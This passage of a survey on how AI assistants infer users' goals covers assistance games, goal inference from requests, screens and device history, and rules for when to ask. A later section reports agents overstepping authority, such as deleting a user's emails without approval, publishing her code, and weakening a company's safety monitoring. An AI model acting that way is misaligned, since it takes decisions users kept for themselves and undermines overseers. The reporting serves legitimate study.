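Even an exact solution to the game would not produce a good assistant if the person in the model behaved unlike real people. The best-known early evidence comes from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a cooking video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soups. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and others trained agents by having them play with copies of themselves. These agents did very well together but much worse with people, because they relied on their partner to make the same optimal moves. Agents trained with a model of human play, learned from recordings, worked better with people.

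In 2021, Strouse and others trained an Overcooked agent without human recordings, using a varied group of artificial partners that included unskilled ones from early in their own training. The agent worked better with people than one trained with a model of human play did. Practising with partners unlike itself may therefore help a machine more than practising with an accurate copy of any one person.

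### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with very few possible goals, usually about ten. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. Each player can move, place a block or break one. Together they gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

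Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but without the blueprint it learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard for the algorithm to tell whether its own had helped. The researchers concluded that PPO was struggling to learn the goal and how to act on it at the same time from a noisy signal.

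AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. To evaluate an action, the search simulates the person's likely responses and averages the reward over the houses the network predicts. During training, the program adjusts the network by comparing its predictions with the real blueprints and the person's actual moves.

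The first tests used a simulated person who had learned from recordings of people, and houses that the assistant had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with extra guidance in training | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
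| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that search mattered for training the network, but the trained network could then help just as well without it.

### Choosing the simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people as training partners. Some learned to maximise the reward. Others learned to imitate real people from recordings of 18 sessions with five players. The player built alone in half of the sessions and had help from an experienced player in the rest. A third kind combined imitation with planning. The table gives one example of each kind. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted the moves of real people building alone.

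| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The reward maximisers built far too fast and predicted people badly, even though one of them was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Pure imitators predicted individual moves well, but their small mistakes accumulated and they fell behind. The combination of the two came closest to real people overall and produced the best assistants, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests.

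They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One predicted the person's next actions, as a code-completion tool does. The other started from the same predictor and learned to imitate a human assistant. With the simulated person, these two saved only about four or five of 245 actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. The researchers left out training on human ratings, a standard step for chatbots, because they saw no easy way to apply it to this game.

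### The human study

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the assistant that imitated a human, AssistanceZero and an expert human assistant, in varying orders. They didn't know which assistant they had.

Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average on a five-point scale of helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This behaviour follows from treating the correction as evidence about the whole house, and nobody had programmed it.

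This is the strongest evidence so far that assistance games can work with real people in a complex task, and separating goal prediction from action clearly helped. But the number of possible goals makes the task sound harder than it was. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements look nothing like a house, and the assistant had trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses. Every block the person places also reveals part of the blueprint directly. The assistant never had to work out what the house was for, and higher-level goals like that are rarely so plain from a person's actions.

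Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a hidden description of a task. A second language model would play the user, and a third model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the hidden task, so the assistant would have a reason to ask about anything the user had left out. The Minecraft results suggest that much would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

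## How language-model agents infer goals from requests, screens and history

Unlike AssistanceZero, most AI agents in everyday use have no component that predicts the person's goal. A language model produces the next message or action from the text and images it receives, and nothing in the system lists the possible goals or stores a probability for each. Any inference about the goal happens as part of producing that message or action.

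The model's training text takes the place of the prior. It contains so many people asking for so many things that the model can usually guess what someone who makes a given request wants. The agent then needs evidence about the particular person. Suppose someone asks an agent to shortlist flats in Leeds:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations learned from text | What most people looking for a flat want | Whether this person is typical |
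| The request | The immediate task and the conditions the person thought to state | Anything the person took for granted or hadn't considered |
| The workspace, such as files and settings | Facts that limit the task, such as a budget in a spreadsheet | Which of these facts matter to the person |
| Memory of earlier sessions | Repeated choices and past corrections | New goals, and whether old preferences still hold |
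| A record of the screen | What the person does without telling the agent, including the listings they reject | Why they do it, and anything that happens away from the screen |

An observer that computes the probability of each possible goal from the evidence can report that two goals are equally likely, but a language model usually acts on one reading of the request, and the user may never learn that there was another.

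### What people leave unsaid

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter sort unstated requirements into four kinds. The first covers what the obvious reading of a request leaves out, such as letting emergency contacts through when Do Not Disturb is on. The second is avoiding irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a document. The third is privacy. Someone who asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier probably expects it to remove internal comments about pricing first. The fourth is accessibility. A user with impaired vision who wants to video-call their grandmother may also need larger text and higher contrast.

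The agent can discover each requirement by exploring a simulated iPhone, but it cannot ask the user anything. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods is easy, but the phone is playing in stereo with the balance far to the right, so one listener would hear very little. The agent has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound changes to mono.

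The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 51% of the first kind of scenario and 42% of the accessibility scenarios, and its scores on the other two kinds fell in between. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of all scenarios, but GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Extra reasoning time added at most 1.5 percentage points.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 partly successful attempts. Agents often acted without looking for relevant information, such as calendar conflicts. They also turned on a feature but missed other settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Only some of these mistakes are failures to infer goals. In the AirPods case, both people obviously want to hear the podcast, and an agent that forgets the balance may know too little about phones.

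### From screenshots to a task

An agent that can see the screen may not need a request at all. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, present a method developed at Google for working out what someone was trying to do on a website or in a phone app. It splits the job between two small language models. For someone searching for a flat, it would work like this:

1. For each step, the first model receives a screenshot and a description of the action, such as clicking "2 bedrooms". It also sees the steps before and after, which can make an unclear click easier to interpret.
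2. It lists the important details on the screen and what the person did.
3. If it has guesses about the person's intent, it puts them in a separate field, which the program deletes.
4. The second model reads the summaries of all the steps and writes one sentence, such as "Find a two-bedroom flat in Leeds for under £1,200 a month".

The program deletes the guesses because they misled the second model. The second model also learned to invent details, because the researchers had trained it on pairs of summaries and original tasks, and the tasks often included details missing from the summaries. Removing those details from the training examples raised the share of correct facts in its output from 76% to 81%.

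To score a sentence, the researchers broke it into facts, such as the city and the number of bedrooms, and compared them with the task the person had received. The F1 score is high only if the sentence includes most of the true facts and few false ones. On websites, the two-stage method scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 when the same small model reasoned through the whole recording at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 0.73. In phone apps, the two-stage method and the larger model both scored about 0.63.

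Both stages lost information. The summaries left out 16% of the true facts, and the second model dropped 18% of the rest. Of the facts in the final sentences, 8% were invented. Of the remaining facts, 20% came from the summaries but were wrong or irrelevant to the task.

People don't always identify the task correctly either. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) asked two language-technology specialists to describe the intent behind 50 web and 50 phone recordings. Two descriptions matched if completing either task would always complete the other. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh only partially matches buying any train ticket there.

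| Full matches | Web | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| People's descriptions with the original task | 80% | 76% |
| The two people's descriptions with each other | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions with the original task | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4's descriptions with the original task | 44% | 59% |

Cohen and colleagues cite the 80% and 76% as the rates at which people agreed with each other, and suggest treating them as a practical upper limit for machines. In the original study, however, these figures measure how often people's descriptions matched the task. The difference matters for the phone recordings, where the two people nearly always agreed with each other but missed part of the task about a quarter of the time. For example, when the task was to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on, the recording showed only someone opening the Wi-Fi settings. The observers described just that, as more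 careful observers would have.

Most of people's mismatched descriptions were too general or too specific. The rest were completely wrong, which happened for only 7% of the web recordings and 2% of the phone recordings.

All these recordings show people carrying out tasks that someone else wrote, so we cannot use them to test whether a machine can infer why a person wants a flat. Cohen and colleagues' method would probably do badly at that, because the program deletes the field that would contain a guess such as "the person is moving for their family".

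### What a phone's history adds

For *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 participants over two months in 2024, and the participants wrote down their intention when they switched apps. Models then had to describe the intention behind a series of actions, or predict the next intention from the previous 50.

The researchers scored the models' answers by how closely their meaning matched the participants' own words, with 1 as a perfect match. The best commercial model scored 0.32 for describing intentions and 0.36 for predicting them. Small models trained on the data scored up to 0.50 and 0.42. The best of these predicted the right category of intention, out of about 120, 54% of the time. The commercial models were fairly old, so current ones may do better. The intentions were only immediate tasks, such as ordering a latte without ice.

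History can also fill in what a request leaves out, as ToM-SWE's profiles do for developers. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two months of records from 91 Android users. They found 775 requests that reflected a habit, such as always using the same shopping app, and removed the habitual detail from the wording. The agent then had to do what the person had done. Its score gave more weight to early steps, because opening the wrong app makes the later steps wrong too.

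| What the agent (Qwen3-VL) received | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete request | 52.9 |
| Vague request | 26.6 |
| Vague request and the most recent records | 33.2 |
| Vague request and the most similar records | 35.4 |
| Vague request and an organised memory | 42.3 |

The organised memory groups past sessions that had similar requests and actions, and gives the agent a typical example from the relevant group. This recovered about 60% of what the agent had lost. But the researchers removed only details that the history could supply, so the test doesn't show how often history can resolve a vague request in practice. The agent also has no history to draw on with a new user.

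The agents were much worse at judging when to offer help that nobody had requested. Lyu and colleagues included 100 situations in which the person needed nothing, and four of the six models offered a suggestion in at least 94 of them. GPT-5.1 offered one in 62, which fell to 49 with the organised memory. GUI-Owl offered the fewest, at 31, but it also missed 43% of the occasions when a suggestion would have been appropriate.

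### Tempo and higher-level goals

Sapkota and colleagues built Tempo to infer the purposes that tasks serve. It takes screenshots of everything a person does on their computer and uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to organise them into four levels. These examples come from the first author's own computer use:

- **Operations** are what happens on the screen, such as browsing YouTube search results for classical music.
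- **Actions** are groups of operations with the same intent. Messaging a friend about a football game, searching for Gareth Bale's retirement and reading Bale's biography formed one action, which was following up on the conversation.
- **Activities** are recurring actions with a shared motive. Tempo grouped watching classical music, ordering food and following election news as managing homesickness and cultural identity.
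- **Strivings** are long-term pursuits that one or more activities serve, such as preserving cultural identity and family connections while living abroad.

Before the recording starts, the user answers twelve questions about their roles, routines and priorities, because a screen may not show, for example, that someone is caring for a relative. The user is not asked for their goals.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated each striving it had inferred for accuracy, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was 1.25, and 80% of the strivings scored at least 1. That share was 79% both for a version without the twelve answers and for one without either the answers or the four levels, so these features did not make individual strivings noticeably more accurate.

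The answers raised the average rating for how well each striving reflected the person's priorities from 1.16 to 1.46. Participants also rated whether the whole set of strivings reflected what mattered to them and not just what they had happened to do. This rating averaged 0.07 without the levels and 0.79 with them, and the full system scored 0.57. For one participant who was making a computer game, the simplest version described efforts to refine how the game felt to play, while the full system described an attempt to establish a professional identity outside his degree.

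Only the participants could judge whether these descriptions were right, but people tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as uniquely accurate. Several participants accepted strivings they found flattering without checking the evidence. Tempo also sometimes relied too heavily on the twelve answers, and it wrongly described one participant as moving into software engineering. It overrepresented work because much of people's family life and health never appears on a computer.

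Tempo lets users rewrite, merge, move or remove the items it infers, and later inferences have to preserve those changes. Users need this control because the same behaviour can serve different goals. Choosing one interpretation without the user would impose it on them, and relying only on stated goals would miss those they haven't yet put into words. Sapkota and colleagues also argue that people should have the final say over how a system that acts for them represents them. In one case, Tempo interpreted messages about research paperwork as an effort to build a professional community. When the first author removed that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and combined two strivings into one.

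Editing works only if people know what they want. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted Tempo to suggest several alternatives.

### The privacy cost

A record detailed enough to reveal people's goals to an assistant could also reveal them to someone else. Sapkota and colleagues warn that Tempo's summary may be more sensitive than any single screenshot, because it turns weeks of behaviour into an account of a person's motives. They recommend protecting it like a password. An attacker might also try to change the summary. Earlier research on a similar system found that spam emails could alter the system's inferences about its user.

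Tempo deletes screenshots that contain details such as card numbers, and a second filter blocks material the user would probably not want to share. Users can also pause the recording or exclude apps. The screenshots stay on the user's computer, but Tempo sends their contents to Google's cloud for analysis. Cohen and colleagues chose small models partly because they can run on the device. Their two-stage method costs two to three times as much to run as simpler methods with the same small model, but much less than using a large one. Even when the model runs on the device, the recording still includes messages from people who never agreed to it.

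Consent can be hard to verify. Participants in Yan and colleagues' study agreed to share their data, but confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from finding out how the manufacturer had recruited the participants or how participants could withdraw.

Being watched can also change how people behave. One person in the Tempo study worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp. A system that learns from a week of such behaviour may infer the goals people would like to have rather than the ones they usually pursue.

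### Learning from a person's choices

An assistant can learn about someone's preferences by making suggestions and seeing what they choose. If a traveller keeps picking expensive direct flights over cheap ones with a stop, the assistant should become more confident that this person cares more about saving time than saving money.

Language models often don't update in this way. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training tend to use simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using simulated travellers who chose between three flights in each of five rounds. The model predicted each choice and was then told which flight the traveller preferred.

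Models trained to imitate a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly did better than models trained to imitate an assistant that already knew the traveller's preferences and always gave the right answer. The program's early guesses were often wrong, but they were sensible given the evidence so far, and a model needs to learn to guess in this way. The models trained on the program's guesses could also apply the skill in new domains.

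Even a model that has learned to apply Bayes' rule perfectly will be misled if it badly misjudges how often someone who cares about money would pay for a direct flight. The flight task is also easier than most real requests, because the designers chose the few features that could matter.

### Requests that change during a conversation

People often add details, change their minds or move on to a related task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested how well models keep up with these changes. It turned problems whose answers a program could check into conversations of up to seven messages. The simulated user revealed a missing detail twice, corrected a detail twice and switched tasks twice. The last message always completed the original problem, so the correct answer stayed the same.

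| GPT-5.5's success rate | Whole request at once | Changing request |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% |
| Web research | 65% | 57% |
| Programming | 86% | 80% |

Some models had much larger drops. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% in programming because it kept using up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching the code. This is a failure to manage its work and doesn't show that the model misunderstood the user.

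Two further tests help separate these problems. In the first, GPT-5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted after each message in the mathematics conversations. It was right 98% of the time when the user had revealed two details, 96% when the user had corrected two details, and 82% when the user had changed the task twice.

In the second test, GPT-5.5 wrote database queries for a user who changed tasks, and its success rate fell from 80% to 65%. When the researchers added a correct summary of the user's current request to every message, the rate rose to 75%. Losing track of the request therefore seems to explain about two thirds of the drop.

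By the end of each conversation, the user had stated all the information the model needed. The test therefore measures whether models can keep track of stated goals, which should be easier than inferring unstated ones.

### Hidden goals behind a plan

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether models could infer goals that a person had left out. In its example, someone asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. With information about the steps the person expected it to take, the chatbot could have inferred the unstated conditions.

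The researchers created 500 planning problems of five kinds, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each, a person had several goals but had told a robot only some of them, or none. The person also had false beliefs about the starting situation. The researchers gave the language model the person's plan, the rules, the true starting situation and the goals the robot already had, and asked it to name all the person's goals and no others.

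Two models completed most of the problems. The stronger one, Qwen3.5-27B, found 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the kind of problem, but gave a completely correct answer in only 12% to 52% of cases. Some problems may have no certain answer. For example, if a plan ends with the robot holding a block, the person might want the robot to hold it, or might not care where it ends up.

None of the models asked questions unless instructed to. In a second experiment, the researchers told them to ask, and another language model answered as the person. The table shows how often each model's answer was completely correct:

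| Problem | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, with questions | Qwen3.5, no questions | Qwen3.5, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a great deal with the blocks but often made Qwen3.5 worse elsewhere. One reason is that 36% of its answers included goals the person didn't have, up from 11%. The simulated person also sometimes gave false information. These were fairly small models, and a real person might have answered more reliably. But the simulated person often just listed the goals, which left the model very little to infer.

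## Deciding when to ask, act or stop

Asking a question doesn't always help, as Sikes and Sreedharan's test showed, and it takes up the person's time. An agent that is unsure of someone's goal therefore needs a way to choose between asking, acting on its best guess and doing nothing. Decision theorists have had a method since the 1960s. They calculate the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before acting, and compare it with the time, money or effort needed to learn it.

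### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone asks an agent to delete an old project folder, and two folders fit the description. Deleting the right one is worth 10, deleting the wrong one is worth −20, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking which one they mean costs 1. If the agent is 80% sure:

- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, because the agent will then delete the right folder.

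The value of the information is 10 − 4 = 6. This exceeds the cost of 1, so the agent should ask. More generally, it should ask whenever

chance of being wrong × (value of the right action − value of the wrong one) > cost of asking

Here, the agent should ask the user if its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 30, and act without asking once it is about 97% sure. If it cannot reach the user, it should act only if it is more than 67% sure, and otherwise leave both folders alone.

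The threshold for acting depends heavily on whether the user can undo a mistake:

| Result of deleting the wrong folder | Value | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| The user restores it and the agent deletes the right one | 8 | 50% |
| The user loses some work | −20 | 97% |
| The user loses the only copy of something important | −200 | 99.5% |

A 99.5% confidence threshold for acting without asking is nearly the same as always asking, because few agents have a good enough record for anyone to trust the difference between 99% and 99.9% confidence.

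An answer that takes no time or effort to get never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average, because they can ignore it. But it doesn't help if they would do the same thing whatever the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when they need to arrive could settle the choice.

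### REVOIR: simulating the reply

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this calculation to requests in ordinary language. Their system, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game. When it answers questions, it works like this:

1. A language model suggests five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become probabilities.
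2. The model drafts an answer and five possible clarifying questions.
3. For each question, it writes the reply that a user with each meaning in mind would give. It then updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and estimates how well that answer would serve the user.
4. It subtracts a cost for long messages. If the best question still beats answering now, it asks that question and starts again.

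If the user can correct a poor answer, answering is also a way to get information. In that case, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering.

The researchers tested this on questions with several valid readings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed more than once. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a particular reading in mind and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1. These results are for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the most generous allowance for long messages:

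| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Standard reasoning prompt (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask for the most information | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

REVOIR was the only method that demanded less of the user when corrections were possible. The differences in score were small, so for this model the main benefit was fewer interruptions. With GPT-5.4-mini and a larger Llama model, the reasoning prompt led to very few questions and clearly worse answers. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason made it ask even fewer questions, apparently because it spent the time improving its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

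REVOIR did better in a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and needed only about a fifth as many questions. Part of this advantage came from seeing examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions.

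### BALI: asking when uncertain

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a simpler rule in BALI, a system for a robot that helps someone cook. The robot infers the dish from what the person says and does, and asks a question when

entropy of the possible dishes / log(number of possible dishes) > current cost of interrupting

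The left side is 1 when all the dishes are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. The cost jumps after each question and then falls steadily, which stops the robot from asking several questions in a row. To choose a question, the robot estimates how much the answer would reduce the entropy. For example, "Do you want something warm or chilled?" would separate oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

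In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot took an average of 4.90 unnecessary steps when it asked no questions. When it asked questions, the average fell to 4.10 with a small language model and 3.12 with a larger one. It asked roughly two questions per session, and its best guess at the dish was right 75% to 79% of the time, up from 57.5%. The researchers also ran three trials with a real robot arm. In one, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and learned from the answer that they were making a salad.

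The rule measures uncertainty instead of value, so it can make the robot ask too early. If oatmeal and a parfait both need fruit, for example, the robot could fetch the fruit and wait to see what the person does next.

### CLEAT: learning from outcomes

Huang and colleagues' method, CLEAT, estimates a question's value by measuring how much asking it changes the agent's success rate. During training, CLEAT runs the same task several times from the same point in a conversation. In some runs the agent asks the question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something else. If the agent succeeds in 60% of the runs with the question and 50% of the others, the question's value is 10 percentage points. A small predictor learns to estimate these differences, and the agent learns from the same runs. After training, the system asks the question with the highest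 predicted value if that value is above zero.

This measures how much an answer helps a particular agent, which can change during training. The benefit grows as the agent gets better at using answers and shrinks as it gets better at managing without them. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor early in training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 63.7% on a travel-planning test after this training, up from 26.7%. The best alternative scored 50.5%. The model still scored 59.5% when the researchers removed the predictor, so most of the improvement was in the agent itself. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, but its lead was less than a point in two of them. In another test, of requests with missing information, it answered 48.4% correctly but found out everything that was missing in only 34.9%, so some correct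 answers may have been lucky guesses.

The training needs many runs with the same user and the same hidden goal, which is practical only with simulated users.

### What breaks the calculation

An overconfident agent asks too little. If the agent with the two folders is 98% sure but right only 80% of the time, it will act and get 4 on average, when asking would have got it 9. The off-switch calculation has the same weakness. REVOIR's method for estimating corrections is also vulnerable to overconfidence, because it sets the chance that the user will object at 1 minus its confidence in its leading interpretation.

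The calculation also ignores goals that the agent hasn't thought of. If every reading on its list calls for the same action, asking a question appears to have no value. The agent that wrote the retry module could have considered several readings of the request, all of which involved resending the failed payments.

Users who cannot answer a question cause less trouble than users who answer wrongly. With 80% confidence and the original payoffs, asking about the folders is worthwhile as long as the user can answer more than one time in six. But if the agent follows every answer, asking becomes worse than acting without asking once more than one answer in six is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the case of users who cannot answer with a simulated user who deflected a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did about as well as the alternatives,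 or better.

All three systems also depend on simulated people. In a small check of REVOIR's simulated user, human judges agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. They would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users may need fewer corrections than the tests suggest.

An agent can also follow a cruder rule that doesn't estimate how useful an answer would be. In *GIST-CMTF*, Babu and Shukla (2026) make an agent ask if its leading guess about the goal is too uncertain or not clearly ahead of the next one. For example, "take care of this email" could mean summarising, answering, archiving or deleting it. A stricter version of the rule requires more confidence before the agent can send or delete anything. In 120 controlled tasks, many of them deliberately unclear, an agent that always followed its leading guess pursued the wrong goal 19.4%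 of the time, compared with 2.5% for one that could ask.

### What the agent can see

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent may act only if each assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent tells the user about it while they can still undo the action. The standard doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so being 99% sure of an assumption isn't enough.

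The researchers tested agents with requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. They changed what the search tool returned and measured how often agents took the requested action without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Search result | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
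| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When shown a count of two records, the newest models always opened the second and then did not act. But when nothing indicated a second record, they were as likely to act as when only one existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better if everything it can look up is the same in both situations.

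Agents were better at noticing a mistaken belief if the user stated it. In another test, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and the record showed that the folder still contained one item. Agents went ahead 67% of the time if the user said nothing about the contents, but only 28% of the time if the user said the folder was empty, which gave them a statement to compare with the record.

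The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search tool returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. Asking the user didn't always help. The newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt, and ten of these followed an answer that didn't distinguish the two customers. The researchers then changed the tool to require a street address before returning either account. When users knew their address, this prevented all the wrong changes without reducing the number of completed tasks.

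### When a good guess is not permission

An agent can infer a goal correctly and still do something that the user hasn't authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives and deletes some of the emails. None of those emails mattered, so the agent had judged her wishes well, but she had asked only for suggestions.

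Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and turned them into 286 tasks. In one task, an agent was allowed to read a forum about a programming error but not to post there, but it published the user's code in a reply. The agents could complete every task without overstepping. Four models ran the tasks with different settings and software, and they exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, settings and software. Because the tasks recreate situations in which agents have gone wrong before, these figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

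Combinations that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. Overall, agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a task (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They may have learned to distrust attackers without learning the limits of what a normal request permits.

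Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking probably caused some of the difference, because the simulated user refused any proposal that went too far. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easier to see.

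Agents can also overstep without reading too much into a request. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a real case much like Emily's. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval, but it began deleting her emails anyway, apparently because it had lost the instruction while processing a large inbox. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

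A value calculation can account for permission by counting an unauthorised action as a loss, even if the user would have liked the result. Deleting Emily's promotional emails would then score badly because she had kept that decision for herself. But an agent that asks permission for everything saves the user little work, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

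### Records of real use

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an automated system read and classified the conversations. It found that something had slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of them, for these main reasons:

| Source of the problem | Share of conversations with a problem |
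|---|---|
| The request was vague and the model misread it | 42.0% |
| The model wasn't capable enough | 28.5% |
| The request was vague | 18.8% |
| The model made something up | 8.3% |

Vague requests thus played a part in about 61% of these conversations, roughly twice the share that the system attributed to limited ability. This is some of the best evidence that misunderstandings are common in practice. But the data exclude Anthropic's agent products, where long tasks give the model more chances to fail at the steps. The classification may also be unreliable, because the researchers refined each category's instructions on only ten sample conversations.

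Many of the problems led to something useful, such as a clearer request. Conversations were productive 67.1% of the time when users checked what the model meant, for example by asking clarifying questions, and 61.8% of the time when they corrected the misunderstanding directly. Rewording the request worked less well. People also tried harder to be understood when more was at stake. Their requests were more specific, and their conversations averaged 12.4 turns for the most serious tasks, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

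According to a jc-aiwiki summary of Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, people who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted it at a rate of 5%, and experienced users at about 9%. Experienced users also let it do more without approval, so they seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

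Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* reports that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information (21%). Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%), which suggests that the agent often carried on without information it could have asked for.

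## Tests that separate misreading the goal from failing the steps

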